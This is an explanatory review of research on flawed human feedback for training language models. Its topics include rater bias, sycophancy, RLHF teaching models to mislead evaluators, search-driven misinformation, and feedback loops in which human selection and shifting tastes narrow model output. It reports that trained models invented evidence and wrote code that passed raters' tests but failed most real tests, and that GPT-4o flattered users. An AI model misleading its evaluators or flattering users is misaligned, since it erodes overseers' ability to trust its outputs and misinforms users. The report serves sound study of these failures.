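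The raters' general impression of a text affected even their answers to specific questions. As an attention check, the researchers showed some texts with the wrong prompt. The mismatch made these texts irrelevant but didn't change their facts, yet raters reported more factual errors in them.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. They found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A developer who trusted the crowdworkers' labels would have penalised the more accurate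 style.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with the overall score, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

Length can mislead in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a reward model was trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The language model tuned with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

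### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than confidence, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those differences to predict which answer the rater chose. It was right on 71.3% of unseen comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

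The same team then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of answer to users who believed them. One kind explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed convincingly. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing one higher 95% of the time.

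The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Persuasive arguments for false claims misled them. The test was deliberately hard, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved from undeserved agreement. The study used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. In a test on 299 examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority's 92% of the time. The researchers applied this grading to HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

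| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and partly harmless, because it also appears when the user has stated a correct fact. It was stronger, and matters more, when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. For the same kind of claim, the margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, and the less agreeable answer had a slight advantage in Community Alignment.

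The raters had different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters compare answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the roles may not explain the whole gap. Still, people are plausibly most tempted to reward agreement when the opinion is their own.

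Rewarding agreement carries a risk even when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

### Rewarding what looks right

Raters can reward the wrong answer without being careless or easily flattered. Suppose a rater is fair and attentive but sees only part of what matters, such as an answer without the documents it cites. The best the rater can do is to consider what might be true given what is visible, and score the answer by its expected value:

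score = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation, given what the rater sees) × (value of the answer in that situation)

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a rater can score answers by how often similar ones have been right. In the rater's experience, answers that quote sources are right 90% of the time and answers that hedge 60%. On a certain kind of hard question, however, the model is right only half the time, whichever way it writes. The rater then scores the quoting answer 0.9 and the hedging answer 0.6, although both are worth 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with these scores prefers the quoting answer 57% of the time, so training pushes the model towards quoting. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all see the same thing and draw the same conclusion.

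For answers that are simply right or wrong, the gap between appearance and reality has an exact form:

share approved − share correct = share falsely approved − share wrongly rejected

A model that maximises approval instead of correctness will tend to widen this gap by leading raters to approve more wrong answers, reject fewer correct ones, or both. Approving more wrong answers is always bad, but rejecting fewer correct ones is good unless the model achieves it by presenting its work at the expense of doing it well.

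A developer who knew exactly what raters could see, and what they would infer from it, could in principle correct for the difference, but nobody knows this in enough detail. The argument also assumes idealised raters and unlimited data, so it gives the direction of the error but not its size.

### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the size of this effect. They had people judge the same model's answers from before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known correct answers.

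The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read, so raters could search the passage but not read it properly.

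The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements.

For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena data. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the collection.

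| Task and reward | False approvals before RLHF | After | All wrong judgements before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

*False approvals are a share of wrong answers, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.*

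False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reading reward and by 18.3 points in programming. The models' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while their correctness barely changed. In one reading condition, raters did worse than chance.

The change wasn't due to raters making less effort. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540). Most individual raters also got worse, including nine of the ten programmers.

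After RLHF, wrong answers were harder to catch. Before it, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In one case, a rater cited its invented economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the collection. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests, but often failed the first test a rater tried.

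### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but dispute that this experiment shows it happening under ordinary conditions.

They had planned to build on the work, but when they reran the reading experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The code had cut each story to its first 482 tokens before the model received it. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

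The critics then gave the whole story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose above 70% during training instead of staying near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three conditions, and they used no new human raters, so they didn't measure false approvals. They also changed the base model and the prompts, which makes the result harder to interpret. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else they changed must also have contributed to the original pattern.

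In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics suspect that this and a tight limit on program length encouraged dense code, but they would be surprised if it explained most of the effect.

The original researchers replied that the flaw in the reward was deliberate. Real raters can't check every answer against a long document, so the researchers withheld the story from the reward model to imitate this limit. They added that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The critics object that the paper didn't mention these choices.

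The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. A hurried rater does resemble a judge who hasn't seen the story. But a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the evidence from the model that has to give them, and a model that can't find the answer can improve little except its argument.

The human results hold despite the criticism, because real people with the passage in front of them did accept more wrong answers from the model after its training. The results show what can happen when a reward ignores evidence that the answer depends on. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues report that models they trained on actual correctness misled raters far less often when the models were wrong. The 24-point increase shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often ordinary RLHF produces models that mislead raters in this way.

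### GPT-4o in April 2025

A commercial case involved the judgements of ordinary users instead of paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

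The checks before release failed for a related reason. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has learned to please them too much.

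This is good evidence that feedback can push a widely used product towards sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory about the user, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Memory may well have contributed. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

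### Searching for the truth about false news

A rater who doubts an answer can look it up. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching online helps people judge news. They gave Americans popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct. Two of the five experiments compared participants who searched online with others who did not, and the other three had the same people judge an article before and after searching.

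| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. Same design, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same design, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser records | +10.7 | +15.0 |

*Change in the share of judgements that rated the article true, in percentage points, when people searched or were encouraged to.*

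Searching online raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. It often raised belief in true ones too, so it made people more trusting without clearly making them better at telling the two apart. Searching helps a rater choose between a true answer and a false one only if it raises belief in the true one more. Belief rose slightly more for true articles in the two experiments with separate groups, but more for false articles in the other three.

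The second experiment shows that searching can undo a correct judgement. Of the people who had rightly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

The likely reason is a "data void", a topic on which a search engine finds little reliable material, so unreliable pages fill the results. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results people saw. People who searched for a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a true article. The increase in false belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who hadn't searched. Reliable results seem to have prevented the increase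 without reducing false belief, but people weren't randomly assigned their results, and those who got poor ones may have differed in other ways.

The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of searches used the false article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable source, while none of the others did.

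Raters could easily make the same mistake by copying a striking phrase from a model's answer into a search engine. If the model learned a false claim from a few unreliable pages, searching for its wording may lead the rater back to them. AI-written search summaries also vary with the wording of the query. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, examined Google results from January 2026 and found that queries phrased as if the searcher believed a conspiracy theory produced notably different summaries, especially for lesser-known stories.

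Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching for information about them. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Perhaps reliable pages on those topics were easier to find, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The experiments of Aslett and colleagues also don't measure the effect of generated text. One took place in June 2020, and the reliability scores in the last one date from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. People were already filling data voids without chatbots. The experiments also used fresh news, whereas raters often check claims such as established scientific facts, for which good sources are plentiful.

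### Copies that look like confirmation

Generated text makes it easier to fill a data void with pages that repeat the same claim. People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A rater might therefore accept a false answer without searching, because it sounds familiar.

Repetition can also mislead someone who weighs evidence carefully. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a web page is twice as likely to make a true claim as a false one. Five pages by people who checked the claim independently would raise the odds that it is true to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If four of the pages are rewrites of the fifth, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. A chatbot can word each rewrite differently, so a rater may not notice that the pages share a source.

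How much of this material raters see depends on how search engines rank it. Graphite suggests that generated articles do badly in search results, but this may not hold in a data void, where so few pages compete that even one that would usually rank low may appear near the top. Graphite's figures also don't show whether a search engine would rank a generated page above or below a human-written page with the same content.

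### Falsehoods published for machines

Some publishers may be trying to reach chatbots more than readers, a tactic called "LLM grooming". The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, mostly republishes material from Russian state media and allied influencers. One of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, but *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had earlier warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

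Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, several times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified.

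The two figures come from different questions and scoring methods. The audit's researchers complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though those answers flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own study is too small to establish the rate. More usefully, they found that Pravda sites appeared almost only in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They conclude that these data voids are the main cause, and they see little sign of successful grooming.

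The two explanations are compatible, because someone who wants to influence a chatbot would do best to publish where there is little competition. Lawfare argues that both are at work. A false page in a data void can mislead raters whether or not anyone intended it to. The material can also reach sources that raters have more reason to trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites.

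A newer test compared chatbots with the search engines that a rater might otherwise use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions assumed the story was true. Six popular chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story uncritically.

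The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed more often than not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. That is fair for everyday use, but a dataset designed to test a model's accuracy may contain many such questions.

None of these studies tested how polluted search results affect preference labels. Aslett and colleagues measured belief in news articles, while NPR and NewsGuard measured the quality of answers. A direct test would give all raters the same pairs of answers, randomly assign each rater to clean or polluted search results, and compare their choices.

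As a rough estimate, if raters searched in 30% of the comparisons that depend on a false claim, and searching raised belief in that claim by 10.7 points, as it did in the fifth experiment, about 3% of those labels would change. That is small compared with the false-approval rates in the experiments with time limits. But raters who search for the same phrase will find the same pages and make the same mistake, so adding raters might not remove the error.

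### What helps raters

More time should help, at least with long documents. The correct answers in QuALITY are the ones that several people chose without a time limit, so patient readers can evidently find them. But more time also costs more. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgement. At that rate, 15 minutes would cost $7.50 to $15, and comparing two long answers might take even longer.

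Expertise also helps, but experts still miss errors. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, and they recommend training knowledgeable annotators with precise instructions and several examples. The programmers in the RLHF experiment were experienced and could run the code, but they tested it on cases that were too easy, and they approved nearly half of the wrong programs written by the RLHF-trained model.

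Asking several raters helps only when most of them are right. Suppose all wrong answers are equally hard to catch and five raters judge each one independently. If each rater approves a wrong answer 29.6% of the time, as the programmers did before RLHF, a majority approves it only 16% of the time. If each approves it 65.1% of the time, as readers did after RLHF with the task-specific reward, a majority approves it 77% of the time. In the second case, voting makes the result worse and also makes the label look more trustworthy.

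Access to sources is useful if the sources are good and the rater reads them. Skywork's annotators produced much better data when they had search engines and chatbots than when they had only the conversation. NPR's results suggest that a chatbot with web access may be a better starting point than a list of links, but raters still need to check its answer. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. Giving raters a few vetted documents would avoid data voids, though somebody would have to choose the documents.

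Programs can do part of the checking. Many of the misleading arguments in the reading task relied on invented quotations, which a program can detect by searching the story for the exact words. The instructions in the repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues describe such a system, which marks each quotation as verified or unverified. It would catch invented quotations but not genuine ones taken out of context, which the models also used.

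A second model can also critique an answer, suggest harder tests for a program or argue the opposite side. These aids may direct a rater's attention to the step most likely to be wrong, but Wen and colleagues note that they are mostly untested on subtle, misleading errors. Success with ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that the aids would catch such errors, because the models trained in their experiment had learned to avoid the mistakes people usually look for. A critique is also model output, and the rater may accept it for the same reasons as the original answer.

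## How exposure to generated content changes what people prefer

Raters' tastes can change even when they have their facts right. If generated content causes the change, the effect can reinforce itself. A model generates several versions of something, people select, share or rate the ones they like, and the next model trains on their selection. That model's output then shapes what people like in the next round.

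Most of this loop already exists for images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset of generated images, includes only the enlarged pictures. The last step, in which seeing generated content leads people to like it more, is uncertain, and the closest evidence comes from experiments on writing.

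### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Whenever a writer paused, GPT-3 suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

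Independent judges then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant opposed it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect also appeared among people who took four to six minutes, and writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

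The assistant changed people's opinions less than it changed their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each slant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

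The researchers did not ask for people's views beforehand, but they assigned the assistants at random, so the groups probably started with similar views. It matters more that they measured opinions only once, in the same session, and deliberately chose a strong slant. Of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, 86% supported its assigned side, a consistency that an ordinary chatbot would rarely show.

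A later study found that people's attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position on more contested questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The two studies share a senior researcher, Mor Naaman, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

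The suggestions may be effective because people write with them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an assistant stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and elaborate on its suggestions, so they end up putting the suggested views into their own words. If this is the mechanism, an annotator who writes demonstrations with an assistant is more likely to be influenced than a rater who only reads two answers and chooses one.

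Exposure to AI output can also shift the judgements of people who write nothing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the system disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. The study reports that this interaction made people more biased themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that bias also carried over in a simulated medical task, when people classified images without help after working with a biased system.

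The influence can push people away from stereotypes as well as toward them. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. However, participants saw the recommendations while choosing, so the change in their choices may not have outlasted the experiment.

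These experiments show that a model can change opinions and judgements, at least briefly. None measured whether people came to prefer one kind of model answer to another, the change that would alter preference data.

### Changes in writing

A larger set of findings concerns what people write with an assistant, which is weaker evidence about what they like. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments in which people's reviews shifted toward the sentiment of the suggestions, whether positive or negative. It also describes Padmakumar and He's study of argumentative essays, in which the similarity between essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that suggestions made writing from different cultures more similar.

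In all these cases, people may have accepted wording they did not especially like because the assistant offered it. If they would go back to their old style without the assistant, their taste hasn't changed. The uniform text is still a problem for pretraining, because crawlers collect it whatever its writers would have preferred.

Vocabulary raises the same difficulty. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that models lean towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns, which fits the growing use of "delve" in Pew's samples of web pages. But counting words can't show whether a page containing "delve" came from a chatbot, a person who used one, or a person who picked up the word by reading. Unscripted speech would be a better test, since nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a conversation, although a lecturer or podcaster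 may still read from a generated script. Even a word that has entered someone's speech shows a habit more than a preference, because people also pick up phrases they find irritating.

### Repeated selection when tastes stay the same

The loop can have large effects even if exposure changes nobody's taste. Suppose a model gives two types of answer, A and B, half the time each. Each user sees two random answers and keeps one. A quarter of the pairs contain two As, a quarter contain two Bs, and half are mixed. If A wins 60% of the mixed pairs, its share of the kept answers is 25% + 0.6 × 50%, or 55%. The next model trains on the kept answers and, if it reproduces them exactly, gives A 55% of the time. In general, if A's share is p,

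next share of A = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

A's share is about 60% after two rounds, 89% after ten and over 99% after 22, and it continues towards 100%. A mild preference therefore removes B almost entirely, even though B wins 40% of its contests with A.

Reference data, which comes from a fixed, trusted source, prevents this. If it makes up 30% of each round's training data and contains A and B equally, then

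next share of A = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × [p + 0.2p(1 − p)]

The share stops changing at about 61%. This is close to the 60% win rate only by coincidence, because the share settles at other values when the amount of reference data changes.

| Reference data in each round | Eventual share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version. Users choose among K outputs, each with a score r, and the probability of choosing an output is proportional to e^r. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When K is very large, one round of selection and retraining changes the probability of each output x to

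new probability of x = old probability × e^r(x) / average of e^r

After t rounds of selection, each output's starting probability is multiplied by e^(t × r), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF in its ideal form multiplies it by e^(r / penalty), where the penalty controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. So t rounds of selection have the same result as RLHF with a penalty of 1/t. For ten rounds the penalty is 0.1, and each further round lowers it. Developers don't have to train a reward model or even see the rejected outputs for this to happen, because people do the optimising when they post only their favourites.

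The theorem also shows that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection therefore makes fast progress while outputs differ in quality and stops when all the remaining ones have the same, highest score. Several kinds of output can survive if people like them equally, but anything they like slightly less eventually disappears. When reference data is included in every round, the average still ends up above that of the reference data. If selected output also makes up less than 1/K of the training data, the proof limits how far the model can move from the reference data. For Midjourney, which shows four pictures, that share would be a quarter.

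Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. When a score favoured airplanes, the model came to produce little else. In another test, the score was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. The class proportions still became uneven over ten rounds, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly even. A preference for something that seems neutral, such as clarity, could similarly reduce how often a model writes about subjects that are hard to write about clearly.

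The proof assumes that everyone shares one score, but a 60% win rate could mean either that everyone leans slightly towards A or that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. With pairs, the formula is the same in both cases, so B disappears even if 40% of people always choose it. With four options, A takes over faster than with pairs if everyone leans towards it. If the public is divided, B's supporters can usually find a B among the four, and repeating the calculation gives B a stable share of about 32%. Offering more choice can therefore protect a minority taste or speed up its loss, depending on how tastes vary between people.

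It also matters who does the selecting. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images that a reward model selected from a web crawl. The reward model was trained on ratings in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset. According to its documentation, the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

### When tastes follow the model

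Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add the missing part of the loop by letting exposure change taste. They describe each output by a list of features, such as topic or tone, and the users' taste by a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature. An output scores highly if its features match the weights. Each round then has two updates. The model's output changes first:

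new share of x = (1 − s) × share of x in the reference data + s × old share of x × H(x)

Here s is the synthetic part of the training data, and H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the share of x. In the first round of the two-type example, H is 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.1, for A. Taste then moves towards what the new model produces:

new w = (1 − d) × old w + d × m

Here m is the average features of the new model's output, and d is the drift rate. If d is 0.1, taste moves a tenth of the way toward the model's output in each round.

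The drift rate can determine which type takes over. Suppose the model gives A 80% of the time, but users' weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Suppose also that choices respond to twice the difference in weights, so users choose B in about 60% of mixed pairs. If tastes are fixed, B gradually takes over. With a drift rate of 0.1, A's share falls to 73% over four rounds, but by then users have seen so much of A that they slightly prefer it, and A eventually takes over. With a drift rate of 0.01, tastes change too slowly to stop A's decline, and B overtakes A in the ninth round and eventually takes over.

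Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single output can permanently take over if it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' tastes. They call this "winner lock-in". Users are then content with the result because their tastes have come to match it. The proof applies only to starting points already close to the end state, and it fails if two outputs have identical features, because selection can't favor one over the other.

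With enough reference data, the system has one stable outcome, which it reaches from any starting point. The theorem requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training data, even if choices hardly respond to taste. At the settings of the paper's own experiments, it would allow only about one synthetic example in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that they derived these limits for the worst case. Much less reference data can be enough. In the two-type example, with the reference data split evenly, solving the two equations for a steady state shows that a third is sufficient. With 30% reference data, whichever type gets ahead settles at about 67%.

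Wei and colleagues tested the feedback loop on CIFAR-10 with simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, the simulated users selected 5,000, and the generator trained on the selection. When the users started with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate in the same way. With 90% real photographs in each round, the classes stayed nearly even whichever preference the users started with. With 50% real photographs, airplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

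The results for text were similar but less regular. GPT-2 generated news items in four categories, and simulated users who preferred sport pushed its share above 90% within ten rounds. Reference data again limited the shift. But when GPT-2 trained only on an even mix of categories, it did not reproduce that mix, and the shares fluctuated from round to round, so the assumption that a model copies its training data exactly fails here.

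These tests provide little evidence about changing tastes. The main runs used a drift rate of 0.01, so after 20 rounds each user's weights were still 82% their starting values. The model's output was also moving towards what the users already liked, so there was little to change their taste. The tests mostly confirm lock-in under nearly fixed preferences, as in the work of Ferbach and colleagues. In a run with a drift rate of 0.3, lock-in took longer because the early output was still varied and exposure to it weakened the users' taste for airplanes.

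Reference data needn't resemble the outcome that a developer wants. The researchers tried to keep each of four classes of picture at 8% or more of the output. When half of the training data came from an even mix of real photographs, all four fell short, at 6% to 8%. When a third came from a mix almost entirely of those four classes, all of them stayed above 8%. The second mix cost slightly more because the researchers had assumed that pictures in these classes were expensive to collect. A similar attempt with news text just missed its target, reaching 14% instead of 15%.

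### Several models and dishonest selectors

Developers usually train on data that also includes other models' output and the choices of those models' users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that, in this case, more human selection can make a model worse for its own users.

Researchers repeatedly retrained two image generators, one for simulated users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Half of each round's data was real, and the other half was generated images that users had selected. The researchers then added more selected images to the warm model's data, raising their share to 60%. This improved the model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered the score when that share was considerably higher, because much of the added material then reflected the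 opposite taste. When the two models depended heavily on each other, both scored badly and the extra selection made little difference.

The two tastes in this test were direct opposites, whereas real groups' tastes usually overlap more. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given enough real data, the gap between a model's score and that of a model trained only on real data is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. Still, developers who scrape popular generated images can't assume that the images' popularity reflects their own users' taste.

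*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers selectors who deliberately choose badly, for example on behalf of a competitor. In its theory, the model keeps moving towards what real users like if the dishonest choices still tend to agree with users' genuine tastes, but may move away if they conflict. In simulated tests on images, choices made to conflict with users' tastes did much more damage than random ones.

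Real data was only a partial defence because it pulled the model's output back towards the mix in the real data rather than the mix users preferred. A developer could instead discard unusual choices, but it may be impossible to tell a saboteur from someone with rare tastes by their choices alone. Wei and Zhang warn that discarding these choices might remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

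### How far tastes might move

The case for lock-in through changing tastes depends on how fast tastes drift, which none of these studies estimated from data on people. As evidence of drift, Wei and colleagues cite the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues and two studies of people's output. One found that writing with a language model alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of the text, and the other found that AI-assisted creation reduces the variety of what people produce as a group. Only the Jakesch experiment measured what people thought afterwards, and it covered one session, so it doesn't show how much of the shift would remain a month later or how much a second session would add.

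The rate probably also depends on the kind of preference. *When Stereotypes GTG* notes that implicit biases are hard to change for long, while weaker attitudes change more easily. A rater's preferences about answer length or bullet points may be closer to weak attitudes than to settled moral views.

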